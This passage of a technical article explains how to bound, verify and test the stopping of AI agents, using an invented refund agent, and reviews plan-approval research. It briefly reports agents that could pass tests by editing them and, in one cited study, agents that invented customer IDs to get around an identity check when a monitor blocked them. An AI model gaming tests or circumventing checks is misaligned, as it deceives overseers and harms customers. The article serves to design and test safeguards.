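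2. The agent has issued no other refunds.
3. Every refunded customer has had exactly one email.

The second test would catch a payment to a 181st customer, but none of the three can detect a mistake in the list itself.

Claude Code's `/goal` command partly separates doing the work from judging whether it is finished. The user states a condition and the agent keeps working toward it. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that after each turn, a second, smaller model reads the condition and the conversation, and returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible" with a short reason. If the condition isn't yet met, the agent uses the reason as guidance for its next turn.

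The smaller model can't run commands or open files, so it depends on what is in the conversation. If the agent runs the tests, the harness puts the real results there, but if the agent only writes that the tests passed, the smaller model has only that claim to judge by. Anthropic advises users to state how the agent should prove the result and to add constraints such as "no other test file is modified", because an agent could otherwise make the tests pass by changing them. For a firmer check, a user can write a "Stop hook", which can run an ordinary script after every turn.

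A condition can also include a limit. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) suggests asking for a web page's performance score to reach 90 and adding "stop after 5 tries". Claude Code displays a count of turns, but the same small model judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached, so the clause isn't a strong bound.

The judgment can also come late, because Claude Code skips it whenever a turn ends with a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) or a background command still running. If the four refund workers ran as subagents, a clause such as "stop after two hours" might not be tested until all four had finished. Claude Code schedules a check-in after 30 minutes, another an hour later, and then one every two hours, but each check-in only prompts the agent to look at the running tasks and deal with any that are stuck.

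### Detecting a lack of progress

The most common pattern in Khan's collection of overruns was an agent stuck retrying a failed step. Some harnesses check for signs of this. Claude Code halts a goal and returns control to the user when the agent has used no tools for several turns in a row. The tool-calling component of Microsoft's .NET libraries limits how many rounds in a row may fail. An agent that alternated between a failed refund and a successful lookup would never trigger either check.

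Measuring the job itself is more reliable. Each refund account moves from "listed" to "refunded" to "emailed", or to "set aside", and never moves back. Once a worker has read its batch, nearly every call should move an account forward. The harness can stop the run if any worker makes five calls in a row without doing so. Counting each worker's calls separately keeps the progress of three workers from hiding that a fourth is stuck.

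This version of the test also limits the length of the run. Each account can move forward at most twice, so 180 accounts allow 360 moves. With at most five calls per move, the run must end after about 1,800 calls, even without the ceiling of 400. The test would also end a run in which two agents keep asking each other for clarification, because new messages don't move any accounts.

A fresh start may help a stalled agent, but the number of fresh starts needs a limit too. One kind of agent team in Microsoft's Agent Framework has separate caps on rounds, stalls and resets, set to 20, 3 and 2 in a Microsoft sample. The developer can also have a stalled team ask a person what to do.

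### Combining conditions

Limits should be joined by "any of", so that the run stops as soon as it reaches one of them. The parts of a success test should be joined by "all of". For the refund run:

stop = success **or** money spent **or** calls spent **or** time up **or** no progress **or** error **or** cancelled

success = all accounts settled **and** no other refunds **and** all emails sent

Suppose the stop condition is instead "stop when every account is settled and the run has made 400 calls". An ordinary run settles its accounts after 368 calls, then has to make 32 more with no accounts left to settle. If one account can never be settled, the run continues indefinitely, even though the limit was meant to stop it in that case.

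The opposite mistake ends a run too early. If success means "all refunds issued or all emails sent", the run stops at the 180th refund, before that customer's email goes out. A similar choice arises where parallel branches join. In AutoGen's graphs, a step set to "all" waits for every branch leading into it to finish, while a step set to "any" runs after the first one finishes. A final report set to "any" would go out once one of the four refund workers had finished its 45 accounts, even if the other three were still working.

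A correctly written limit can also have no effect. In Microsoft's Agent Framework, an orchestrator decides which agent responds next. Microsoft warns that when a developer supplies a custom orchestrator, the framework ignores the maximum number of rounds and the termination condition set in the usual place. The developer has to set both on the orchestrator itself.

### What the frameworks do by default

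| System | What normally ends a run | Default cap | At the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **LangGraph** | The graph has no more steps to run | A set number of "supersteps" | An error |
| **OpenAI Agents SDK** | Text of the right type, with no tool call | 10 turns | An error, or a substitute answer |
| **Microsoft's .NET tool-calling client** | A reply with no tool call | 40 rounds per request, or 3 failed rounds in a row | The client stops calling tools |
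| **Claude Code's `/goal`** | The second model's verdict | None, unless the user writes one into the condition | The second model decides |

LangChain's LangGraph represents an agent as a graph of steps. It works in rounds called supersteps, in which several steps may run at once, and it stops a run that reaches a set limit on supersteps. According to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, such a run has often fallen into an infinite loop, for instance because step A leads to B and B leads back to A. But complex graphs may also reach the limit "naturally", which is a false stop. LangChain advises developers to look for a loop if they weren't expecting many rounds, and to raise the limit if the graph is complex.

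The OpenAI figure comes from a copy of the version 0.6.0 documentation on Tessl, and a later version may differ. With one tool call per turn, ten turns would let each refund worker read its batch, issue five refunds and send four emails. The four workers together would refund 20 of the 180 customers and leave four of those without an email. The company would have to raise the cap, ideally to a number based on the plan. Each worker needs 92 calls, so 100 would be reasonable.

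Microsoft (2026) describes Agent Framework as the successor to AutoGen and to Semantic Kernel, another of its frameworks. AutoGen's standard agent made one round of tool calls unless the developer allowed more. Agent Framework's agent continues until it can give a final answer, with what Microsoft calls built-in safety mechanisms against infinite loops. The .NET figures come from *FunctionInvokingChatClientTests.cs*, a file of automated tests for the tool-calling client. An older copy of the client's code, *FunctionInvokingChatClient.cs*, set no limit by default. Because an update could change the defaults, a company should write its caps into the declaration.

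### Bound coverage

A limit can work perfectly on each agent and still leave the whole job unlimited. Bound coverage means whether a limit applies to the entire repeated path that it is meant to stop. Suppose that each agent may take 10 turns and start 3 others, to a depth of three levels below the first. The number of agents is then at most

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40

and together they can take 40 × 10 = 400 turns. A fourth level would raise this to 121 agents and 1,210 turns. Without the depth limit there is no bound at all, even though every agent still stops after its tenth turn.

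The limit on starting agents also needs precise wording. If "start 3 others" means three on every turn, each agent can start 30 over its 10 turns, and three levels allow 27,931 agents and 279,310 turns in total.

The limit on how many agents each agent may start is still needed when there is a depth limit. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a setting on its no-code app-building platform that caps how many times in a row workflows can schedule themselves or one another. A workflow that directly schedules 1,000 others creates 1,000 runs, each only one level deep, so even a strict depth limit allows them all.

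Counting turns has a similar gap. TanStack's *maxIterations* caps model turns, but a single turn can contain many parallel tool calls. A refund worker capped at 10 turns could read a batch of 45 refunds and pay them all in the next turn, so a limit on refunds has to count the refunds themselves.

Retries can defeat a limit on calls. Suppose a worker issuing a refund stops after 10 calls, and a separate script restarts it whenever it stops with an error. If the refund always fails because the card has expired, and each attempt takes a minute, the worker makes 600 calls an hour for as long as the script runs. Allowing three attempts limits the total to 30 calls. But if another program can run the script up to three times, the limit becomes 90, because nested retries multiply. *When Agents Do Not Stop* looks for loops like these in published code.

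The refund company can avoid most of these calculations by having calls from all the workers, their helpers and any retries count toward one shared limit of 400. The count must be stored outside the program that restarts, or each restart will reset it to zero.

### What should happen after a stop

A stop can leave the job half done, so the harness has more to do than halt the model:

1. It starts no new actions, and finishes or undoes the current one. It can cancel a database change that isn't yet permanent, but it can't recall a payment, so it waits for the payment service's reply.
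2. It records the state of every account, the counters, any action with an unknown result, and the condition that ended the run.
3. It withdraws the workers' access to the billing and email tools, so that a worker that missed the signal can't carry on. It also unlocks the accounts so that staff can help those customers.
4. It tells a named person why the run stopped, what remains and what decision it needs.
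5. When that person agrees, it resumes from the record, with the counters where they were.

Frameworks support these steps unevenly. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a LangChain user, nirgi, reports that once LangGraph raises its recursion-limit error, the program that started the agent doesn't get the partial results. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how a graph can track its remaining steps and return its results before reaching the limit.

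In OpenAI's kit, a developer can replace the error with a final answer, such as a message that the agent couldn't finish within its turn limit. This is friendlier to a user, but another program might treat the message as the result of a completed job. freeCodeCamp's log avoids that problem by recording which limit ended the run. However, it keeps only one row per turn and leaves out the details of tool calls, so the refund company couldn't use it to find out whom the agent had paid.

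Resuming a run can also reset a limit without notice. When a user resumes a Claude Code session, the goal carries over, but the turn count, the timer and the starting point for counting tokens reset. The same behavior in the refund example would allow another 400 model calls each time the run resumed.

### The 97th customer

Agent Framework can save checkpoints that include each component's state, the messages waiting between components and the position in the workflow. But a checkpoint doesn't record what has happened in the outside world since it was saved.

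Suppose the refund agent has refunded and emailed 96 customers. It then refunds the 97th customer $30, but the server crashes before the executor can mark the account "refunded". The other three workers are between payments. The executor's log shows 96 refunds totaling $2,880, but the company has paid out $2,910.

When the run resumes, the 97th account is still marked "listed", so a worker tries to refund it. The precondition prevents a second refund if the billing records already show the first. If the records are a few minutes behind, the customer gets another $30. The run would then end with 181 refunds and $5,430 paid, well under both ceilings, so neither would expose the mistake.

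A unique key for each refund (programmers call it an idempotency key) prevents the second payment:

1. Before paying, the executor writes "pending" in its log with a key built from the account and the charge, such as `refund-account97-charge2`.
2. It sends the key to the payment service along with the request.
3. The service makes the payment and stores the key and the result in one indivisible step.
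4. The server crashes.
5. On resuming, the executor finds the pending entry and sends the same request with the same key.
6. The service recognizes the key, pays nothing and returns the original result. The executor marks the account "refunded" and releases the email step.

If the crash had come before the request reached the service, the service would have no record of the key and would make the payment for the first time. The executor can send the same request without checking whether an earlier one arrived.

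The key must identify the refund, not the attempt. If the executor generated a new key for each attempt, the service would treat a retry as a new refund. The service must also keep its keys long enough. If it deleted them after a day, a run that stopped on Friday and resumed on Monday could still pay the refund twice. Emails also need a key, although sending an apology twice does much less harm than paying a refund twice.

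Before the crash, the run had used 197 model calls: 4 to read the batches, 192 for the first 96 customers and 1 for the 97th refund. It needs 171 more to finish, or 175 if the workers have to reread their batches. With the counter carried over, it has 203 calls left.

### The refund agent's stop conditions

The executor tests these conditions before every action, and the run ends as soon as any one of them is true:

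| Condition | Exact test |
|---|---|
| **Success** | All three tests of the payment records and email log pass |
| **Total refunded** | The next refund would take money spent and reserved above $6,000 |
| **Number of refunds** | A worker requests the 201st |
| **Model calls** | A worker needs the 401st |
| **Time** | The run has been active for two hours, not counting any time it was stopped |
| **No progress** | Any worker has made five calls in a row without moving an account forward |
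| **Unrecoverable error** | The billing system rejects the executor's password, the executor can't write to its log, or the payment service reports a different amount from the one requested |
| **Cancellation** | A billing manager presses "stop" |

The two-hour limit also needs a timer that runs separately. A worker waiting for a reply that never arrives takes no further actions, so a test that runs only before actions would not enforce the limit.

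A single refused payment, such as one over $60, doesn't end the run. But each refusal counts as a call without progress, so a worker that keeps proposing forbidden payments will stop the run at its fifth attempt.

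## Testing the limits before deployment

The refund agent has eight conditions that should end its run, but nobody has yet seen any of them work. The company can prove a little about them from the harness's code, and programs can search the code and the plan for mistakes. For everything else, the company has to run the agent on invented accounts and try to break each limit.

### What a company can prove about stopping

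In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

Proofs about particular programs are still possible. The refund harness can keep a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one before every model call, and it can block further calls once the counter reaches 400. Nothing lowers the counter, so the harness makes at most 400 calls, whatever the model writes. The loop is then certain to end unless a call hangs, and the separate timer for the two-hour limit covers that case.

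This proof shows only that the run will stop. A run that ends at 400 calls may leave customers waiting, and a single call was enough to delete PocketOS's database. Nobody can prove from the loop that the agent will finish its job or avoid doing harm before it reaches the limit, because both depend on what the model writes.

### How Linux checks programs before loading them

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, uses this kind of check. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the kernel. A program stuck in a loop there could freeze the whole machine. Before the kernel loads a program, a component called the verifier examines it and rejects it if the verifier cannot show that the program is safe and will end.

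eBPF Docs' *Verifier* explains the method. The verifier follows every path through the program and tracks the range of values that each variable could have. If a value is between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is above 20, the verifier follows one branch with 10 to 20 and the other with 21 to 30. It may examine at most a million instructions. Loops use up this allowance quickly, because the verifier works through every pass. A loop that runs 100 times over 20 instructions, with a few branches, counts as a few thousand.

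*A different approach to BPF loops* (Corbet, 2021) reports that the BPF verifier originally rejected all loops. Since 2019 it has accepted loops that it can show to be bounded, but it still rejected some safe programs because they had too many combinations to work through. A new function, `bpf_loop()`, reduced this problem by moving the loop into the kernel. The program supplies the action to repeat and a maximum number of passes, and the kernel counts the passes. The verifier no longer has to simulate each pass, and the time to check one program fell from nearly 30 seconds to 0.15 seconds.

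The refund harness also keeps its counter where the model can't reach it. The company could go further by adopting the verifier's policy and refusing to start an agent unless it can show that the agent has a strong bound. This would reject some agents that would have stopped anyway, but adding a counter to them is much easier than rewriting a rejected eBPF program.

The verifier has the gap in bound coverage described in the previous section, because one eBPF program can hand over to another and the verifier checks the two separately. Developers often split a long program this way to stay under the limit, so the kernel needs a separate cap on the length of the chain. A company that approves agents one at a time has the same gap if the agents can start each other.

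### Searching code for unbounded loops

Most agents never go through a check like the verifier's. *When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, a tool that looks for unbounded agents by static analysis, which means examining code without running it. It works in five steps:

1. It reads a project's Python files and lists the loops, model calls, tool calls, limits and exits.
2. It adds connections that the code doesn't show directly. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can create a loop by connecting a later step to an earlier one, without writing a loop in Python. IAL-Scan has models of eight such frameworks.
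3. It combines all this into a graph and finds the groups of steps that lead back to themselves.
4. It keeps the groups that the agent can reach and that repeat something costly, such as a model call, or something that grows, such as the message history.
5. It checks whether an effective bound covers each repeated path. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count. Neither does a cap on an inner loop if the outer loop has none.

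One failure it found was in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes for developers to build on. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds "Respond with a real output" to the history and calls the model again. The program doesn't limit the number of retries, so if the model kept returning empty replies, the loop would continue, and each call would cost more as the history grew.

The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public projects and found 340 candidate loops in 264 of them. A language model (GPT-5.5) then discarded the candidates it classified as harmless, which left 74 reports. Two of the researchers read the code behind each report, and the team confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects.

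| Pattern | Confirmed failures |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error | 17 |
| Repeated tool calls | 16 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 |
| Workflow loops | 9 |
| Messages that set the agent off again | 7 |
| Other | 5 |

All 68 confirmed failures lacked a strong bound by definition, since the researchers confirmed a failure only if no strong bound covered the loop. Most of the six false alarms involved a limit that was hard to see in the code, such as a framework's default of three rounds.

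The 47 projects are 0.7 percent of the total, but the real share could be much higher because nobody knows how many failures IAL-Scan missed. The researchers used two other AI-based methods to search the 264 projects with candidates and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed, but they didn't run those methods on the other 6,285 projects. They confirmed the failures by reading code, not by running the agents, so the study doesn't show how often these loops run away in practice.

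The language model's filtering was also inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same candidates. A survey of thousands of projects needs a filter of this kind, but a company checking its own agent doesn't, because a programmer could read every candidate. The affected projects averaged only 1.3 candidates each.

A simpler check looks only at the agent's configuration. *λ_A* (2026) describes a tool with 26 rules, one of which reports an error when a group of agents has no limit on turns or rounds and no phrase that ends the conversation. A group with only the phrase would pass this rule, but IAL-Scan would treat it as unbounded because the models might never write the phrase.

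### Looking for paths around an approval gate

Some tools check an agent's workflow for missing approvals and dead ends. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts a graph of the steps from an agent built in any of four common frameworks. To check whether a person must approve every refund, the program removes all the human steps from the graph and tests whether the refund tool is still reachable from the start. If it is, some path bypasses the approval, and the program prints it. This could expose a branch for "urgent" customers that a developer connected straight to the refund tool.

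The program also checks that every reachable step has some path to an exit. This check is weaker than IAL-Scan's test, because a retry loop passes if it has an exit, even one the model may never take.

Xavier and colleagues tested the program on 18 workflows they wrote themselves. It found structural defects, such as dead ends, in 27 percent of them and missing human gates in 55 percent. The researchers acknowledge that these figures don't show how common such faults are in real products.

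### Checking a plan against rules

A company can check a plan more thoroughly if the plan is written as code or as a graph. *U-Define* (2026) explains that a model checker takes a set of rules and a model of a system's possible states and the moves between them. It then explores every possible sequence to see whether any breaks a rule.

One rule for the refund agent might be: "The agent never issues a refund unless a billing manager has already approved the list." In temporal logic, a notation for rules about order and time, this is

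AG(refund → approved)

where A means "on every path", G means "at every point" and the arrow means "implies". The term "approved" becomes true when the manager approves the list, and stays true.

The refund program in the section on writing plans has no approval step. A model checker would reject it and return a path that breaks the rule: start, read the charges, refund. To pass, the program needs an approval step before the loop and a branch that ends the run if the manager says no.

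That program also had a bug, since it skipped any account that failed its test without reporting it. A second rule would catch this: "Whenever the agent reads an account, it later sends an email or sets an account aside." With F for "eventually", the rule is

AG(read → AF(email or set aside))

The checker would find a path on which the agent reads an account, the test fails and the program ends. An executor that checks one tool call at a time would miss this fault because it is a missing step.

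*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker of this kind for CaMeL, the system described earlier in which a planning model writes the whole plan as a Python program. The software converts the program into a finite set of states and passes it to a model checker before any tool runs. If the plan breaks a rule, the software describes the offending path in words and prompts the planning model to repair the plan. This repeats until the plan passes or reaches the repair limit.

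The researchers tested the checker on an agent that responds to security alerts. They wrote seven rules and, for each one, a plan that broke it. The checker caught all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL's own checks caught one. This shows that the checker works as designed, but it is little evidence of how well the checker would catch faults that nobody wrote a rule for.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, the checker could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. The other six depend on facts that are available only during the run, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. The checker also treats each loop as a choice between another pass and an exit, without counting passes. Because it can't distinguish 180 refunds from 201, the executor still has to enforce the quotas.

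A formal rule can also fail to do what it was meant to do. One of the seven rules is supposed to require human approval before the agent cuts a computer off from the network, but it checks only whether the plan has requested approval. A plan that continued after a refusal would pass, unless the approval tool itself stopped the run.

Using language models to translate requirements into formal rules adds further errors. Dantas and colleagues report that when models translated plain-language requirements into temporal logic, 44 to 86 percent of the results had the right meaning, depending on how the system resolved ambiguities. Nikolaou and colleagues limit such errors by having the model choose from ten templates and fill in tool names, while ordinary code writes the formula. This should prevent malformed rules, but the model can still choose the wrong template.

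### How long a plan can be

The number of states to explore can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. According to Dantas and colleagues, whose main literature search ended in May 2026, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. Jobs that take hundreds of actions, such as repairs to large software projects, are too long to check exhaustively.

The refund plan has 360 refunds and emails when written out in full, far above that range. A loop reduces it to a handful of steps that a checker has to examine only once, however many accounts there are. The company should therefore give the checker the loop and have a simpler program check the list of accounts for duplicates and wrong amounts.

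Some checks can handle much larger plans. Agentproof finished in under a second on graphs with up to 5,000 steps. Its basic tests only follow the connections between steps, so their running time grows in proportion to the graph's size. That result has the survey's lowest certainty rating because it comes from one study of a few workflows.

These methods can only check a plan that already exists. If an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one, the checker can examine only the agent's tools and harness beforehand. Dantas and colleagues recommend monitoring such agents while they run.

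### Dry runs

A dry run shows what an agent would change without changing it. Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud servers and databases, is a good model. The user describes what should exist, and the command `terraform plan` compares this with what exists now and lists everything Terraform would create, change or delete. `terraform apply` then makes the changes. The user can save the plan to a file and have `apply` carry out exactly that plan.

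In a dry run of the refund job, the agent would go through all 180 accounts, but the refund tool would only record the name and amount for each refund. A person could then compare this list with the billing records. The executor shouldn't have the payment password during a dry run, because only telling the model not to pay anyone would be soft enforcement.

If the company approves the list, it should have the executor carry out that list rather than ask the agent to do the job again, because the model might make different choices the second time.

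A preview can also go out of date. Suppose the dry run finishes at 9:00, the company approves the list at 11:00, and in between an employee refunds three of the customers by phone. If the executor follows the list without rechecking it, those three customers get a second refund, costing the company about $90. Terraform will not apply a saved plan if its record of the system has changed since the preview, but it can miss a change made by hand that didn't update that record. The refund executor checks its preconditions just before each payment, so it would catch all three cases if the phone refunds were in the billing records.

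Some problems appear only in real transactions. A dry run won't reveal that a customer's card has expired if only the payment service can detect it. After the dry run, the company can run a real batch of five customers, which puts at most $300 at risk, and check the payment records before it releases the rest.

### Triggering every stop condition

The refund agent should normally finish without reaching any of its limits, so a hundred successful runs could leave every limit untested. The company should therefore trigger each stop condition on purpose, whether or not it has a legal duty to test (covered in a later section).

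The tests need a copy of the billing system with invented accounts, a payment service that moves no money, and no connection to the real billing system or payment service. In most tests, a script should replace the model and send the tool calls the test requires. The model might never request a 201st refund, but the limit has to hold if it does.

| Condition | How to trigger it | What should happen |
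|---|---|---|
| **Success** | Settle all 180 accounts. Then repeat the run with one email missing from the log | The first run ends as a success. The second must not report success |
| **Total refunded** | List 101 accounts that are owed $60 each | The run ends after 100 refunds, at exactly $6,000 |
| **Number of refunds** | List 201 accounts that are owed $10 each, and raise the ceiling on model calls to 500 | The run ends at the request for the 201st refund |
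| **Model calls** | Look up all 180 accounts one at a time, so that each takes three calls | The run ends at the 401st call, with just under 50 customers waiting |
| **Time** | Stop the payment service from replying to any of the four workers | The separate timer ends the run after two hours, and four payments stay marked as pending |
| **No progress** | Have one worker keep retrying an expired card while the other three work normally | The run ends at that worker's fifth call in a row without progress |
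| **Unrecoverable error** | In three separate tests, change the password, make the log read-only, and report a payment of $35 when the executor requested $30 | No new payment starts |
| **Cancellation** | Press "stop" while all four workers have a payment in progress | Those four payments finish and appear in the log, and no others start |

The refund limit test needs a higher ceiling on model calls. The agent sends an email after each refund, so it needs more than 400 calls to reach its 201st refund, and the ordinary ceiling on calls would end the run first. A tester might then conclude that the refund limit worked, even if nobody had switched it on. Each test should therefore check which condition ended the run. The tester can also repeat the test with the limit switched off, and it should then fail.

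Limits can also be too strict. A run with 100 accounts owed $60 each should finish successfully at exactly $6,000. The executor should refuse a single payment of $61 and let the run continue.

Faults that depend on timing need their own tests, because an ordinary test may never produce them. To test the shared budget, the tester can set the recorded total to $5,940, hold all four workers just before they reserve $60 each, and release them together. Only one payment should go through. To test recovery from a crash, the tester can shut down the server after a payment goes out but before the executor records it. When the run resumes, the customer should have exactly one refund and the counters should continue from where they stopped.

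The scripted tests cover the harness, but the company also needs to test how the real model reacts when the executor refuses a call. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions by customer-service agents. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks both safely and correctly. When blocked, they tried other routes, such as inventing customer IDs to get past an identity check. This was a single study of two open models, and stronger models may do better. But a company that counts only blocked actions could wrongly conclude that such an agent works, so its tests should also count how many customers get the right refund.

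### How much a clean record shows

If the harness's code is simple and the test creates the exact situation the limit is meant to catch, one pass is strong evidence that the limit works. The real model behaves differently from run to run, so the company needs many runs to estimate how often the model fails.

Suppose the agent fails in a fraction *p* of runs. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is

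(1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance of 299 runs without a failure is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 4.95 percent. With 298 runs, it is slightly above 5 percent. So if the company sees no failures in 299 runs, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent, meaning that if the rate were 1 percent or more, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures.

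| Clean runs in a row | Failure rate they rule out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | 10% or more |
| 59 | 5% or more |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

A rate just under 1 percent may still be too high. If the company ran an agent with a 1 percent failure rate once a week for a year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 41 percent. Testing for a much lower rate is expensive. At 368 model calls per run, 299 runs take about 110,000 calls, or roughly $2,200 at two cents a call, and 2,995 runs would cost about ten times as much.

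The calculation also requires independent runs. Suppose the 299 runs use 13 sets of invented accounts, 23 times each, and whether the fault appears depends entirely on the accounts. The repeats then add no information, so the company has only 13 useful tests, which rule out failure rates above about 21 percent. The 180 refunds within a run aren't independent either, since a worker that misreads one account may misread the whole batch in the same way.

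The company can't leave a failure out of the count. With one failure, it needs 473 runs in total to support the same claim. If it fixes the agent instead, the count should start again from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different version. The same applies if the company changes the model.

Even 299 varied runs are evidence only about conditions like those in the tests. If none of the invented accounts contained a hostile note, the runs don't show how the agent would handle one. The agent's failure rate under attack is especially hard to estimate because an attacker can keep trying different notes until one works. The company should rely on the executor to block payments outside the approved list, however well the model has performed.

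## What people catch when they review a plan

Tests of the refund agent's limits can't show that the 180 customers on its list are the right ones. A person has to judge that, usually when asked to approve the plan before the agent acts. Users reject plans far more often than they reject single commands, but in experiments they have also trusted many wrong plans. Better review screens help somewhat, and programs can take over much of the checking that people do badly.

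### How an approval gate works

An approval gate for a plan usually has four steps:

1. The agent explores with tools that can read but not change anything. The refund agent could look up charges, but its refund and email tools would be off.
2. It writes a plan, and the run pauses.
3. A person accepts the plan, edits it or rejects it, ideally with a reason that the agent can use in the next version.
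4. Once the person accepts, the harness turns on the tools that make changes.

Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has a similar mode. In it, the agent can search and read a project but can't modify it, and it asks about the user's goals before proposing a strategy (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). Claude Code's plan mode is slightly looser. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent may also run commands that a second model has approved, so keeping this stage read-only can depend partly on that model's judgment.

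This kind of gate controls when the agent can start making changes, but holding the agent to the plan afterwards is the job of an executor. Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a research system for agents that use a web browser, has a second gate for that stage. *Magentic-UI* (2025) separates "co-planning", in which the user and the agent work on the plan together, from "action approval", in which the system asks again before an action that it can't reverse.

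### One review or hundreds of prompts

The agent could ask the manager before every action instead of submitting a plan for review. The refund run would then require 360 prompts, one for each refund and each email, which would take an hour at ten seconds each. In the same hour, the manager could review the plan and spend 20 seconds on each customer, with the whole list on the screen.

The whole list also gives a reviewer information that no single prompt can. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the general point that an action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it. For example, a request to refund $30 to one account looks the same whether or not the company overcharged that customer. If a fault marked 10,000 ordinary charges as duplicates, each prompt would look normal, but a reviewer would see an unusual total of $300,000 in the plan.

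Many approval prompts don't describe the action clearly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that most prompts in commercial products display a raw command on a single line. Plans and previews of file changes give the user much more information for judging the action.

### Anthropic's figures on plans and prompts

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of requests to perform a single action.

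A 3 percent rejection rate isn't necessarily bad, because most commands are harmless and users should approve them. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

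Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic's automated classifier, a second model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 percent). The testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed, so adding human review to the classifier in this test would have raised the total stopped to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point.

The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This fits older research, summarized in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), showing that people pay less attention to a browser warning after they have seen it many times.

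These figures can't establish that people review plans much better than commands. A user may reject a good plan because they want a different software library or a smaller change. A billing manager could reject the refund plan over the tone of the apology without noticing that the refunds would go to the wrong customers. The testers reviewed single commands, and nobody planted errors in plans to see how many reviewers would miss.

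The comparison with the classifier has gaps too. Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands the testers and the classifier stopped, but not how many safe ones, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The testers also weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own database was at risk.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to make this case, since it was about to replace manual prompts with the classifier as the default for most of its subscribers. It also cites real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the classifier. But Anthropic didn't assign users to either mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The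 tester study is better evidence because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

### Rules that allow more than they seem to

People who tire of prompts often find ways to avoid them. Anthropic says that 62 percent of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks or set a shell command to run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Users can also avoid prompts by writing "allow" rules, which Anthropic applies with only a few exceptions, such as deletions of critical folders. A rule might allow only the command that runs a project's tests, but some users allow `python` followed by anything. That broader rule would let the agent run a script it wrote to delete files or send customer records to a stranger.

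In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5 percent allow any command, and another 43 percent have rules allowing whole interpreters, which are "essentially equivalent in practice". Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 43 percent is a share of all active users or only of those who had written rules. If it is only of those who had written rules, about 21 percent of all active users have allowed whole interpreters, which is still a lot of people who have probably allowed far more than they intended.

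Approving one command can have the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run. The paper analyzes 290 user reports, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts that told the user too little.

Before adding a rule, the refund company should work out the worst thing an agent could do without breaking it. If a rule allowed any refund of up to $60, for example, the agent could pay $60 to anybody, any number of times.

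### Experiments on plan review

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and planning a trip, with plans written by GPT-3.5. Three of the plans were flawed. One group of participants could edit the plans, a second could correct the agent during the run, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

In the two groups that couldn't edit, 79 to 97 percent of people trusted each flawed plan. They trusted the correct plans about as often (81 to 97 percent), so their trust barely depended on whether a plan was correct. The researchers suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them look trustworthy.

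Editing helped with one of the flawed plans. The currency task required two exchanges, but the plan combined them in a single step, and the agent could perform only one action per step. No run succeeded without editing, compared with 10 to 13 percent with it. But participants also made the three correct plans worse, lowering their average quality from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. On the alarm-setting task, correct results fell from 89–95 percent to 75–82 percent. Editing was also more mentally demanding.

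Some mistakes arose only when the agent carried out the plan. The trip plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, being able to step in during the run raised the share of correct results from 6 to 23 percent. A reviewer can't catch this kind of error before the run unless the plan names the exact choice.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models make fewer planning mistakes. But people aren't necessarily better at finding the mistakes that remain, which may be more plausible. The participants were also handling simulated money, so they had little to lose.

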